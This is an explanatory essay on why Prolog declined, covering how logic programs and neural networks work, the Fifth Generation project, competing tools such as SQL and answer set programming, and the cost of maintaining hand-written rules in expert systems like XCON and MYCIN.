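# Why Prolog lost ground to neural networks, and whether hand-written rules can be combined with machine learning

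## How Prolog and neural networks work

Prolog is a programming language that dates from 1972. A Prolog program consists of facts and rules, and the computer answers questions by drawing inferences from them. In the 1980s Prolog was among the leading languages for artificial intelligence, and Japan's state-funded Fifth Generation computer project was based on logic programming. Most AI systems today use neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets from data. Researchers have tried many ways to combine hand-written rules and learned weights in a single system.

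The word "Prolog" causes some confusion. It names one language within logic programming, a wider family in which a program is a set of logical statements and running it means deducing what follows from them. The family also includes Datalog, a language for querying databases, and answer set programming, which suits puzzles and scheduling problems. *The Early Years of Logic Programming* (Kowalski, 1988) uses "Prolog" only for the language, because claims that hold for logic programming in general can fail for Prolog, and vice versa. Writing down what human experts know as rules is a separate idea, a way of building systems that people have used in Prolog, in Lisp and in languages whose rules have no logical reading.

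### Marseille and Edinburgh

Prolog was a by-product of a project that Colmerauer set up in the summer of 1970 to make a computer reason from texts in French (Colmerauer and Roussel, 1992, *The birth of Prolog*). Kowalski, a logician at the University of Edinburgh, visited the group in Marseille in 1971 and again in the spring of 1972. He and a colleague had devised SL-resolution, a procedure for proving theorems mechanically. It appealed to the Marseille group because it kept its unfinished work on a stack, much as an ordinary programming language handles procedure calls, and so seemed likely to run fast. Roussel wrote the first Prolog system in 1972. His wife suggested the name, which is short for *programmation en logique*.

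The first large Prolog program had 610 clauses and held short conversations in French. In one, the user typed that every psychiatrist is a person, that every person a psychiatrist analyses is sick, and that Jacques is a psychiatrist in Marseille. The program could then confirm that Jacques was a person and say where he was. It replied "I don't know" when asked whether he was sick.

Prolog's founders wanted slightly different things from it. Kowalski, who admits to having felt a faint revulsion for programming, most valued the discovery that computation could be a form of deduction, while Colmerauer wanted something that worked on real problems. Prolog still reflects both aims, because a program can be read as a set of true statements or as a list of steps the machine carries out in order.

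### One query, step by step

Here is a family program, simplified from one that Hermenegildo, Morales and Lopez-Garcia (2024), in *Teaching Pure LP with Prolog and a Fair Search Rule*, use with beginners:

```
parent(susan, mary).
parent(susan, john).
parent(mary, michael).
parent(john, david).

ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y).
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), ancestor(Z, Y).
```

The four `parent` lines are facts and the two `ancestor` lines are rules. The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a capital letter marks a variable. Under the first rule, called the direct rule here, any parent is an ancestor. The second rule is recursive because it defines an ancestor in terms of another ancestor. X is an ancestor of Y if X is the parent of some Z who is an ancestor of Y. Every line here is a Horn clause, a rule with at most one conclusion. A fact is a Horn clause with a conclusion and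 no conditions.

To apply a rule, Prolog matches a question against the rule's conclusion by unification, which means finding values for variables that make two expressions identical. Genesereth and Ginsberg (1985), in *Logic Programming*, illustrate it with pairs like these. `parent(X, bob)` and `parent(art, Y)` unify if X is art and Y is bob. `parent(X, X)` and `parent(art, bob)` do not, because X would have to be both art and bob.

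Now take the query `ancestor(susan, david)`: is Susan an ancestor of David?

1. Prolog starts with the direct rule. Unification sets X to susan and Y to david, which leaves one subgoal, `parent(susan, david)`. None of the four facts matches, so this attempt fails.
2. Prolog backtracks. It undoes the values it has just set and turns to the recursive rule, which yields two subgoals, `parent(susan, Z)` and `ancestor(Z, david)`.
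3. It works on subgoals from left to right and on facts from top to bottom. The topmost match for `parent(susan, Z)` is `parent(susan, mary)`, so Z becomes mary and `ancestor(mary, david)` remains.
4. The direct rule would need `parent(mary, david)`, which is not there. The recursive rule leads through Mary's only child to `ancestor(michael, david)`. The program lists no children for Michael, so both rules fail for him.
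5. Mary's branch is now exhausted. Prolog goes back to the most recent choice that still has an untried alternative, which is `parent(susan, Z)`, and takes `parent(susan, john)`. Z is now john.
6. For `ancestor(john, david)` the direct rule needs `parent(john, david)`. That is a fact, no subgoals remain, and the answer is yes.

The same six lines can answer other questions. The query `ancestor(susan, Y)` lists Mary, John, Michael and David, and `ancestor(X, david)` lists John and Susan. The steps of a successful derivation also justify its conclusion, so when a user wants to know why the program reached that conclusion, it can display the facts and rules it used. Genesereth and Ginsberg count this among the main advantages of logic programming.

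### The same logic in another order

In logic, "A and B" means the same as "B and A", and nothing depends on which of two true statements comes first on the page. In Prolog a good deal depends on it. Suppose a programmer reverses the two conditions of the recursive rule, to give

```
ancestor(X, Y) :- ancestor(Z, Y), parent(X, Z).
```

and moves it above the direct rule. Logically the program is unchanged. But the query about Susan and David now produces the subgoal `ancestor(Z, david)`, the topmost rule applies to that as well and produces another subgoal of exactly the same form with a new variable, and so on until memory runs out. Blackburn, Bos and Striegnitz (2003), in *Clause ordering, goal ordering, and termination*, make this double change to a program about descendants, and their query ends in a stack error.

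Moving the direct rule back to the top but leaving the conditions reversed causes a fault that is harder to notice. Prolog then finds that Susan is David's ancestor, but if the user asks whether David is Susan's ancestor, the program runs forever instead of answering no. Hermenegildo and colleagues show a similar case with a slightly different recursive rule, where standard Prolog returns all six ancestor pairs in the family and then hangs instead of reporting that there are no more.

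The order of a rule's conditions affects how fast Prolog answers a query, even when there is no risk of an infinite loop. Genesereth and Ginsberg consider the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. To list Art's grandchildren, Prolog goes through Art's few children and looks up the children of each. With the conditions reversed, it would go through every parent-child pair in the database and check whether Art was the parent's parent. But the reversed order is faster for finding somebody's grandparents, so no single version of the rule suits both queries. Kowalski expressed the general point as "Algorithm = Logic + Control". Prolog's control is fixed, so a programmer who wants different behaviour has to rewrite the logic.

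Later Prolog systems offer partial solutions. One is tabling, which records subgoals and their answers so that the program does not pursue the same subgoal endlessly. With tabling, the family program stops in either order. Tabling does not help when expressions can grow without limit. Hermenegildo and colleagues define the natural numbers as zero, the successor of zero, and so on, and ask for every number together with its square. Standard Prolog returns the pair zero and zero, then hangs. Breadth-first search, which extends all branches of the search level by level, lists the pairs one after another indefinitely, but it uses more memory and time. Prolog uses depth-first search by default, following one branch to its end before starting the next, because this needs little more than a stack.

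Prolog does not cover all of first-order logic, the standard formal logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". Genesereth and Ginsberg give the example that if Art is Bob's parent, then Art is Bob's father or Bob's mother. This rule falls outside Prolog because it has two alternative conclusions, and a Horn clause can have only one.

Prolog's search also makes it an incomplete prover, meaning that it may never find a proof of something that follows from its premises. If the clauses are all Horn clauses, every answer sits at some finite depth in the tree of possible derivations, but depth-first search can follow an endless branch and never reach the answers beyond it. Kowalski had worked on search methods himself and found this hard to accept. By his own account, it was around 1976 before he appreciated the balance Prolog had struck between a rather primitive theorem prover and a very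 high-level programming language. The Marseille group was less troubled, and in 1973 it also dropped the "occur check", which stops unification from setting X equal to an expression that contains X, because the test took too much computation. Without it, Prolog can occasionally derive something that does not follow from its premises.

### What Prolog does with "not"

The family program contains no statement that anybody is *not* a parent. Prolog handles such cases by negation as failure, which *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) defines as a rule of inference that concludes not-P if every possible proof of P fails. The rule rests on the assumption that whatever the database does not imply is false, which *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) named the closed-world assumption. Reiter's example is an airline timetable. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver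 with Toulouse, a reader concludes that the flight does not connect them.

The closed-world assumption greatly reduces the number of facts that people have to write down. Reiter describes a school with four teachers, three students and four recorded facts about who teaches whom. Under ordinary logic, the question "who does not teach student B?" has no answer, because the database doesn't record who does not teach whom. Somebody would have to add the eight negative facts by hand, and in a database of realistic size, the negative facts vastly outnumber the positive ones. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is the two teachers with no entry for B.

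In return, the database has to be complete. If nobody knows whether a certain teacher takes a certain student, the entry is missing and Prolog answers "no" instead of "unknown". The French program of 1972 could reply that it did not know whether Jacques was sick, but a bare Prolog query over the same facts would fail, and the user would see "no".

Reiter also proved that the closed-world assumption never makes a consistent set of Horn clauses contradictory, so limiting each rule to one conclusion has a benefit besides speed. Other clauses don't have this guarantee. For example, one can prove neither a nor b from "a or b" alone, so both are false under the closed-world assumption, which contradicts "a or b".

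Negation as failure also allows new information to remove old conclusions, which cannot happen in ordinary logic. *Logic Programming and Deductive Databases* (Brass, 2017) gives the example of a library where a book counts as available if the library owns it and nobody has borrowed it. With no loan on record, Prolog concludes that the book is available. Once a loan is added, Prolog no longer draws that conclusion.

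### Rules that act on data

Many rule-based systems of the 1980s were not Prolog programs but production systems, whose rules work differently. *OPS5 User's Manual* (Forgy, 1981) describes this design for OPS5, a language from Carnegie Mellon University. The program keeps a store of current data, called the working memory, and each rule pairs conditions with actions. In one of the manual's sample rules, roughly, if there is an active goal to find a block of some colour and there is a block of that colour, the program records a pointer to the block and marks the goal as satisfied.

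The interpreter finds all the rules whose conditions match the working memory, selects one, carries out its actions, and starts again with the altered memory. It halts when no rule matches. This is forward chaining, from data towards results, whereas Prolog chains backward from a question to the facts that would answer it. Datalog systems often run forward too, so direction alone does not separate the two traditions. The deeper difference is that a production rule is an instruction, which may delete things from memory and is neither true nor false.

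Expert systems, programs that apply rules elicited from human specialists, came in both kinds. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes one of the best known, R1, also called XCON, which worked out how to configure computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation and ran on a predecessor of OPS5. R1's later troubles are therefore evidence about hand-written rules, but not about Prolog.

### One neuron, with numbers

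A neural network contains no rules that anybody wrote. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Take a neuron that estimates the price of a flat, in units of 100,000 euros, from the number of rooms and the distance to the city centre in kilometres. Let the weights start at 0.5 for rooms and 0.2 for distance, values chosen more or less at random. For a flat with three rooms, two kilometres out, the neuron computes

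3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.9

or 190,000 euros. The flat in fact sold for 150,000, so the estimate is too high by 0.4. Training needs a single measure of how bad this is, and a common choice is the square of the difference, here 0.16.

The gradient is the direction and rate at which this error changes as each weight changes. For a squared error it comes to twice the difference times the input:

- rooms: 2 × 0.4 × 3 = 2.4
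- distance: 2 × 0.4 × 2 = 1.6

Both values are positive, so raising either weight would increase the error, and the weight for rooms has the larger effect. The training procedure therefore lowers both weights slightly. With a step size of 0.01, the weight for rooms falls from 0.5 to 0.476 and the weight for distance from 0.2 to 0.184. The neuron's estimate for the same flat is now 179,600 euros, and the squared error has dropped from 0.16 to about 0.09. Training repeats this update over many examples, often millions or more.

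Useful networks connect large numbers of neurons in layers, with each layer taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Between layers, the network applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. Without this function, all the layers together would be equivalent to one big weighted sum. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates the gradient for every weight, working backward from the error at the output, layer by layer. The arithmetic for each weight is hardly more complicated than in the example above, though a large network has billions of weights.

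A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, or part of a word, from the ones before it. It writes by predicting repeatedly, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions and answer questions.

### Editing a rule and adjusting a weight

Suppose David has a daughter, Emma. Somebody adds the line `parent(david, emma).` to the family program, and Emma acquires three ancestors: David, John and Susan. No other answer about ancestors changes, and anyone who can read the line can check whether it is true. The trouble is that somebody has to know about Emma and type her in, and the same goes for every other fact and rule the program will ever need. (The independence of one line from another is not perfect either. Clause order can upset it, and so can negation.)

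Nobody had to write a rule for the neuron, because the training step adjusted its weights using only a sale price. But that step also changed the estimate for a flat that played no part in it. The neuron's estimate for a one-room flat five kilometres out fell from 150,000 to 139,600 euros, which may or may not be an improvement. With two weights, a person can still see what happened and why. In a network with billions, each answer depends on a vast number of weights and each weight affects a vast number of answers, so nobody can correct a single line as they could in a program, or read the weights as a list of rules.

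In a neuro-symbolic system, a learned network and explicit symbolic rules both contribute to the answer. For example, a network might recognise two handwritten digits in a photograph while a logic program adds them up. The network supplies the probability of each statement about which digit is which, and logic programmers call such a statement a neural predicate. Programmers therefore don't have to write rules for recognising digits or train the network to add.

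## How far Prolog declined, and the causes that had nothing to do with neural networks

"Prolog declined" can mean that fewer people use the language, that fewer people use logic programming in any form, or that AI researchers turned away from explicit symbols. These don't always happen together. A company that replaces a Prolog program with a Datalog query has stopped using Prolog but still uses logic programming, and database programmers may keep writing rules long after AI researchers have lost interest in them.

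### Measuring the decline

The usual measure of a language's popularity is the TIOBE index, a monthly ranking that a Dutch software company compiles from search-engine results. TechRepublic's *TIOBE Index for November 2026* (2026) lists skilled engineers, courses and third-party vendors among the factors behind it. Prolog ranked 36th in both 2012 and 2018, according to a discussion among Prolog users, *Prolog 29th most popular language according to TIOBE Index*. Its position then fluctuated. TIOBE (2020) ranked it 45th in March 2020, with a rating of 0.18%. In August 2021 it returned to the top 20 after an absence of 15 years (Dice, 2021). TIOBE ranked it 22nd in April 2024, at 0.79%, and TIOBE (2025) ranked it 28th in November 2025, at 0.58%.

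Prolog can hardly have gained that many programmers between March 2020 and August 2021. Ratings near the bottom of the table are so close that in 2020 only 0.04 percentage points separated 39th place from 45th. In November 2025 the index ranked Prolog five places above TypeScript, even though much of the code for modern websites is written in TypeScript. The index is therefore nearly useless for comparing small languages or tracking one of them from year to year. It does show that Prolog is far from the mainstream. *Revisiting Popular Programming Languages* (Benson, 2026) combined TIOBE with three other rankings, and Prolog is not in the resulting top ten.

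These figures all come from long after the 1980s, so they cannot show the fall itself. Publication counts go back further. In *The socio-historical trajectory of Prolog*, Fichen (2024) gathered details of hundreds of articles in the digital library of the ACM, a professional society for computing. According to Fichen, people considered Prolog a major language for AI in the 1980s, but it faded into obscurity in the 1990s. Article counts measure researchers' interest, though, and can miss commercial use, because a company that has run the same Prolog program for ten years has no reason to publish about it.

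No single count covers logic programming as a whole, partly because many of its users don't call it that. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) offers a rule of thumb that to be a Prolog, a system must run a certain two-line program for joining lists, exactly as written, and must also run it in reverse to take lists apart. Datalog, traditional answer set programming and Mercury, a language that combines features of Prolog and functional languages, all fail this test. A programmer who moves from Prolog to one of them no longer counts as a Prolog user but still writes logic programs.

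*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) offers a better measure for AI research. It compares two sets of publications from the Web of Science, a large index of academic literature. The "symbolic" set holds 65,522 publications that mention terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover", "Lisp" or "Prolog". The "connectionist" set, named after an older term for the neural-network approach, holds 106,278 that mention terms such as "artificial neural network", "perceptron" or "deep learning". The paper plots the ratio of cited publications in the two sets over the decades. Symbolic work dominated from the early 1960s. The study's French text, *La revanche des neurones* (2018), dates the return of a clear connectionist lead to the mid-1990s.

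The search terms affect this result. The symbolic list leaves out "Datalog" and "answer set programming", so it misses some of the logic programming that grew after 1990. It includes "minimax", which is a method for playing games but also a common word in statistics. Engineers in many fields also use artificial neural networks to fit curves, without any interest in AI. The study is good evidence that academic attention moved from symbols to networks, but weaker evidence of exactly when. It provides little evidence about Prolog, which is one of fourteen search terms on the symbolic side.

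### The argument from timing

Prolog declined in the 1990s, but neural networks came to dominate AI only after 2012, when one won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They therefore did not cause Prolog's initial decline, although they may explain why it never recovered.

The weak point in this argument is dating the rise of neural networks to 2012. Research on them had revived in the 1980s, and by the count of Cardon and colleagues it was ahead of symbolic research by the mid-1990s, just when Prolog was fading. Some students and grant money may well have gone to neural networks instead of logic. But neural networks could also have pulled ahead partly because work on expert systems collapsed for other reasons.

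The argument is stronger for people who used Prolog in their jobs. A neural network of 1995 could read handwritten digits, but it could not use a company's personnel records to list everyone who reported, directly or indirectly, to a given manager, so it was no substitute for a Prolog program that did. *PROLOG en son temps* (Rohmer, 2024), an account of Prolog from the side of industry, describes a gradual fading between 1992 and 2022 and lists what companies invested in instead: general-purpose chips, the internet, growing volumes of data, deep learning, social networks and mobile phones. Neural networks are on that list, as deep learning, but companies were investing in most of the other items well before them.

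### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Maarten van Emden, a pioneer of logic programming, blamed Prolog's decline on the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project. As the essay *Why did Prolog lose steam?* summarises his argument, the project could have been the application that made Prolog indispensable.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the project from 1982 to 1992. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at 54.15 billion yen (about $417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Kowalski (1982), in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, described the target for 1990 as a machine that ran logic programs on many processors at once and handled knowledge rather than numbers. The engineers were to build a "super personal Prolog machine" within three years and use it for the rest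 of their work. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who chaired the project's theory group, argued that logic programming brought together previously separate trends in software engineering, databases, computer architecture and AI. Rohmer suspects that Prolog was also chosen because it was not Lisp, the language of American AI.

Logic seemed a good match for parallel hardware. In the family program, one processor can try the direct rule while another tries the recursive rule. This is called or-parallelism. Two Japanese researchers had already built a small machine for it from 24 cheap microprocessors, 16 of which did the searching. And-parallelism, where processors work on the conditions of a single rule at the same time, is harder. The recursive rule requires some Z who is both Susan's child and David's ancestor, and two processors that look for Z separately may find different people.

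The project built its Prolog machines, known as PSI, and then a series of parallel ones. But its engineers gave up Prolog when they had to combine logic programming with parallel hardware. According to Körner and colleagues, the difficulty was backtracking, which interacts in complicated ways with many processes running at once. While visiting the project's research centre, Ehud Shapiro designed a language without backtracking, which led to KL1, the language at the core of the later work. KL1 relies on committed choice, meaning that the machine takes the first rule whose opening test succeeds and never returns to the others. If the query is whether Susan is David's ancestor, a committed-choice program might select Mary as the child to follow, fail, and stop without trying John. The programmer can avoid this by writing out the search explicitly, but Prolog appealed to programmers because it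 searched automatically.

Tech Monitor reported that when the ministry ended the project, it admitted missing its goal of computers that solve problems by inference as people do. Most of the participating companies had built only one-off prototypes. The software was to go into the public domain, but it would be of little value unless somebody paid to convert it for commercially available machines. Körner and colleagues judge the project more favorably, crediting it with results in parallel databases and automated theorem proving, and with training a generation of Japanese researchers. But they also think that leaving Prolog behind reduced the project's impact.

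In *Middle History of Logic Programming*, Hewitt (2009) raises the opposite question, whether logic programming contributed to the project's failure. The outcome alone can't answer this, because the project combined new hardware, a new language and very ambitious applications at a time when general-purpose chips were overtaking special-purpose machines of every kind. The later machines also ran KL1 rather than Prolog, so their failure is weak evidence of how well Prolog worked on an ordinary computer.

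Fichen's findings suggest that the Japanese project damaged Prolog's reputation even without testing the language. The number of Prolog publications rose and fell with the perceived state of the project, yet only a small fraction had any direct connection with it. Most dealt with expert systems and databases.

The project in Tokyo probably affected European papers about databases through research funding. The United States, Britain and the European Community all started research programmes in response to Japan, and the computer makers Bull, ICL and Siemens founded a joint centre in Munich whose programme, Rohmer writes, was entirely about logic programming. Once the Japanese threat had faded, much of the reason for funding such work was gone.

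Rohmer says the fall started with the recession of 1992 and 1993, not with the Japanese failure. He says the expert systems of the time worked well but were expensive to develop and tied up skilled staff, and companies in a recession had other priorities. How well the systems worked and how much they cost to maintain are disputed. A recession explains why companies stopped spending, but not why they didn't come back to Prolog when business improved.

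Lisp's decline is a reason not to blame the Japanese project too much. Lisp had no comparable project to discredit it, yet it lost its commercial standing in AI at about the same time. This suggests that much of Prolog's decline was part of a general retreat from the AI of the 1980s. The Japanese project made Prolog's rise steeper than Lisp's and may have made its fall steeper too.

### The same rules in other tools

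The author of *Why did Prolog lose steam?*, who offers the essay as a personal view and not as a history, accepts that the Japanese project may have mattered but thinks something else mattered more. Much of the excitement about Prolog came from declarative programming, in which the programmer states what a solution must look like and leaves it to the machine to find one. Other tools gradually came to offer enough of this that people no longer needed Prolog for it. The essay's example is this rule, which makes A the uncle of B if A is male and has a sibling C who is a parent of B:

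```
uncle(A, B) :- male(A), sibling(A, C), parent(C, B).
```

In SQL, the standard language for querying databases that store their data in tables, the same definition looks roughly like this:

```
CREATE VIEW uncle AS
SELECT m.name AS a, p.child AS b
FROM male m
JOIN sibling s ON s.person = m.name
JOIN parent p ON p.parent = s.other;
```

A view is a table that the database computes from other tables when someone queries it. The repeated A in the Prolog rule links `male` to `sibling`, and the repeated C links `sibling` to `parent`. The two JOIN lines do the same in SQL. A user can query the view for a person's uncles or for a man's nieces and nephews. SQL is better than Prolog here in one respect, because a database chooses the order of the conditions for each query, whereas a Prolog programmer has to choose one order for the whole rule, as with the grandparent rule.

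SQL at first had no way to express recursion, so it could define uncles but not ancestors. It gained recursive queries in the 1990s:

```
WITH RECURSIVE ancestor(a, b) AS (
  SELECT parent, child FROM parent
  UNION
  SELECT p.parent, r.b
  FROM parent p JOIN ancestor r ON r.a = p.child
)
SELECT * FROM ancestor;
```

The parts before and after UNION correspond to the direct rule and the recursive rule. The database starts by copying the four parent-child pairs. On the next pass it adds the pairs Susan and Michael, and Susan and David. Another pass finds nothing new, so it stops with the six correct pairs. It cannot hang the way the badly ordered Prolog programs did, because it works forward from a finite set of data and discards duplicates.

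Datalog, which researchers began to develop in the late 1970s, offers recursion in notation close to Prolog's. It excludes nested expressions, so it cannot express the earlier definition of the natural numbers. This would be a real loss in a general-purpose language but hardly matters in a database. Datalog did not displace relational databases, but SQL eventually gained much of what it offered, and companies already kept their data in SQL databases.

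Prolog also competed with business-rule engines such as Jess and Drools, which companies use for decisions like whether a customer qualifies for a discount. These engines descend from production systems in the style of OPS5 and borrowed little from Prolog. The essay describes them as Prolog without variables, and so simpler to think about, but both allow variables in their conditions. They had the practical advantage of running inside Java, the language many companies were using for everything else.

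Answer set programming has a better claim to be Prolog's heir. Körner and colleagues call it arguably one of the largest successes of logic programming. Here is a program that colours a map:

```
1 { colour(R, red); colour(R, green); colour(R, blue) } 1 :- region(R).
:- border(R, S), colour(R, C), colour(S, C).
```

The first line gives every region exactly one of three colours. The second has no conclusion, and it rules out any colouring in which two neighbours share a colour. The solver, a program that searches for solutions to such constraints, begins by replacing the variables with actual names. For a map of ten regions, the first line becomes ten rules without variables. The solver then looks for a combination of true and false statements that satisfies all the rules. The order of the lines makes no difference, and the search always ends, though it may take a very long time. The number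 of rules without variables can grow enormously when there is a lot of data, so people mostly use the method for hard puzzles, such as timetabling, that involve fairly small sets of things.

Fichen's finding that Prolog was strongest in expert systems and databases supports the idea that other tools displaced it, because rule engines and SQL were alternatives in those areas. The dates support it less well, since recursive SQL, answer set programming and the Java rule engines all arrived when Prolog was already fading or later. They can explain why few people missed Prolog and why so few came back, but they cannot have started the decline. Plain SQL without recursion could have started it if it was enough for most of the work, which it may have been.

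### Faults of the language

*Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* was written in part by people who develop Prolog systems, so its list of the language's weaknesses carries some weight. Beginners can easily write programs that loop forever or use enormous amounts of memory. Most Prolog systems do not check types, that is, whether a rule is getting the kind of data it expects. If a user of the family program misspells Susan's name in a query, Prolog reports no error and answers "no", just as it would if Susan were not an ancestor. Körner and colleagues note that type errors are often the cause when a program ends without an answer or never ends.

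Programs are also difficult to move from one Prolog system to another. An international standard fixed the core of the language in 1995, but implementers universally ignored a later part on how to divide a program into modules. Most systems have libraries for solving numerical constraints, but these share no common interface. Tabling, which prevents many infinite loops, also varies from system to system. Prolog has no standard package manager, the tool with which users of other languages download and install each other's code. Its users are few and spread over separate forums, often one per system. The paper calls the lack of anyone in charge the largest threat. Every implementer consulted for it agreed that the systems should be more compatible, but none had time to do the work.

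Rohmer reports more immediate complaints from engineers, who could not find competent programmers, could not predict how long a query would take, and had trouble connecting Prolog to software in other languages. Some came to see it as a Swiss Army knife, handy in rare situations but always inferior to a conventional program once a problem was stable and well understood.

These complaints are convincing reasons not to choose Prolog, but they don't fully explain its decline, because most of the faults were already there in the 1980s, when Prolog was on the rise. During the boom, governments and large companies paid for specialists who could work around the faults, and afterwards they mostly stopped. JavaScript had plenty of faults too, but every web browser ran it, so programmers put up with its faults and eventually repaired many of them. Prolog never had a platform like that. Van Emden's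 argument is more plausible as the claim that the Fifth Generation project was the one serious chance to create such a platform, and that Prolog's faults mattered more after the project failed.

The most likely account is that funding ran out first, for reasons that included Japan, the recession and disappointment with AI generally. Conventional databases and rule engines then took over the work, and the state of the language gave newcomers little reason to try it. Nobody knows how much each cause mattered, because nobody has counted how many Prolog projects ended and what replaced each of them.

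### Where logic programming runs today

The decline of the language did not take the paradigm with it. One thriving use is program analysis, where software looks for faults in other software without running it. Suppose a security team wants to know whether text that a stranger types into a web form can end up in a command to the database. A tool extracts facts from the source code, such as which variable receives its value from which other variable, and applies rules like these:

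```
tainted(X) :- user_input(X).
tainted(Y) :- assigned(Y, X), tainted(X).
```

Under the second rule, Y is tainted if the program copies the value of a tainted variable X into it. This rule has the same recursive structure as the ancestor program, with variables instead of people. CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding security holes, runs queries of this kind on very large programs, using a query language with roots in Datalog.

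Access policies are another case. A company may want a rule that employees can read a document if they belong to the team that owns it or to any team above that one. Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source tool for enforcing such rules, has its own language, Rego, modeled on Datalog. The closed-world assumption is an advantage here, because a system that cannot show that somebody has permission should refuse access.

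Prolog survives in smaller niches. Körner and colleagues point out that the specification of the Java virtual machine, which runs compiled Java programs, uses Prolog clauses to define the type checks on those programs. Prolog serves only to state the rules precisely, and the makers of Java systems implement the checks in other languages. Prolog also has a long record in computational law, beginning with a version of the British Nationality Act, and Oracle's software for automating policy decisions was originally built on Prolog. Rohmer cites NEXSIS, a national system for managing French fire service operations, as a current application that relies largely on Prolog. Erlang, a language designed for telephone networks that WhatsApp and Cisco now use, began as an interpreter written in Prolog and still has similar syntax, but it is no longer a logic programming language.

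IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, used Prolog for part of its language processing, with techniques that researchers had developed for writing grammars as logic programs. When Prolog returned to TIOBE's top 20 in August 2021, the note that Dice quoted still cited Watson as a current user, ten years after the broadcast.

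## The cost of writing and maintaining rules by hand

Rohmer judged that the expert systems of the 1980s worked well but were expensive to develop, and the same could be said of hand-written rules in any language. The labour of getting knowledge out of people or texts and into formal rules is usually called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The idea goes back to *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), in which Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and leading advocate of expert systems, described knowledge acquisition as a critical bottleneck for AI.

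The bottleneck consists of four kinds of work. People have to find out what the specialists know, turn it into rules that a computer can run, make the rules work together, and keep them correct as the world changes. At the company with the best-documented expert system of the period, most of the trouble came after the knowledge was in the system, although the name suggests that getting it in is the hard part.

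### Configuring computers with rules

That system was XCON. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let its customers choose from hundreds of optional parts, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. A typical order had about 90 components, and about one order in five lacked something it needed. Employees called technical editors checked the orders and drew diagrams of where each part went. DEC had tried and failed three times to automate this with conventional programs, according to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986). In December 1978 it turned to John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon, and McDermott started with a few days of tuition and two manuals.

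Here is one of XCON's rules, much simplified from the English version given by McDermott in *The Formative Years*:

```
IF   the current task is fitting modules into backplanes
AND  the next module is a multiplexer for terminals
AND  it has no panel space yet
AND  a suitable backplane has enough free slots
THEN start the task of checking panel space
```

A backplane is a board with slots for circuit cards. The first and last lines of the rule only control the order of the tasks. XCON is a production system, so it is evidence about hand-written rules but not about Prolog.

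In the autumn of 1979 six experts checked XCON's output for 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and DEC expected the program to get at least 90% of orders right soon. But from May to December 1980 the assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports split fairly evenly into five groups: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong data about components, errors in the order as typed, and complaints where XCON had made no mistake. Faulty or missing rules therefore affected roughly 16 orders in 100. McDermott's explanation is that the 50 orders were a tiny sample of the possible ones, and that XCON had still processed few orders.

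XCON did improve, and by 1986 it configured more than 97% of the orders for DEC's VAX-11 computers, according to Bobrow and colleagues, who estimated that over 50 person-years of work had gone into it. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page, puts the savings at $25 million a year. If a person-year cost DEC $100,000, which is only a guess, the work cost about $5 million, which XCON saved in ten weeks. XCON paid for itself even if the savings figure is several times too high.

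### Getting experts to say what they know

The first version of XCON took about three person-months to build and had about 250 rules. It could handle simple orders, and McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had about 750 rules, so the special cases had taken about twice as many rules as the basic job.

McDermott got this knowledge by showing experts what XCON had done with an order and asking what was wrong with it. Each objection usually led to several new rules, one for the mistake and others for related situations it brought to the expert's mind. Asking for everything in advance did not work. The experts swore they had told McDermott all there was to know about two of the subtasks, so he wrote ordinary Lisp procedures for those. The experts were wrong, and his group later replaced the procedures with about 25 rules.

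Compton and Jansen's explanation, based on their trouble maintaining GARVAN-ES1, a system for interpreting thyroid tests, is that experts never report how they reached a decision. Instead, they justify it, and the justification depends on who is asking and what the alternatives are. A doctor who says "it's an underactive thyroid, because this hormone is high" may be explaining why it isn't an overactive one. That answer works in context but makes a bad general rule. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* notes that experts' answers also become rather speculative on cases they have never met. This is a problem for a large system, which has to cover many combinations of data that no expert has seen.

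Writing knowledge down as rules loses some of it. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey examined the rules of MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, and found that the people who wrote them had used a good deal of unstated knowledge to choose and order the conditions. For instance, one rule checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism. The age condition has no medical purpose in that rule and is there only to stop the program from asking whether a small child is an alcoholic. Someone who doesn't know this might well delete or move the condition.

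*Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN team's book, describes a related weakness in the rules, which used the same format for definitions, causes, statistical correlations and coincidences observed at one hospital. MYCIN could give good advice without distinguishing them, but the team came to believe that separating them would make the rules easier to build, maintain and understand.

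### How a new rule breaks an old one

*OPS-5 Rules*, another teaching page, contains an invented rule in the style of XCON. Roughly, the rule applies when the current goal is to give a cabinet a power supply, the cabinet needs more than 5 amps and there is enough room. The program then installs a PS101 supply and replaces the goal with choosing a power cord.

Suppose DEC starts using a different power supply in computers for export. A programmer copies the existing rule, adds the condition that the order is for export, and changes the type of supply. Both rules now match an export order. OPS applies the more specific rule, meaning the one that has all the other's conditions and at least one more, so it applies the new rule. That rule deletes the goal, so the old rule no longer matches, as the programmer intended. But if the programmer forgot to copy the line that sets the goal for the power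 cord, exported computers will leave the factory without a cord. The old rule and the rules about cords are unchanged, each is still correct when read alone, and tests on domestic orders won't reveal the mistake.

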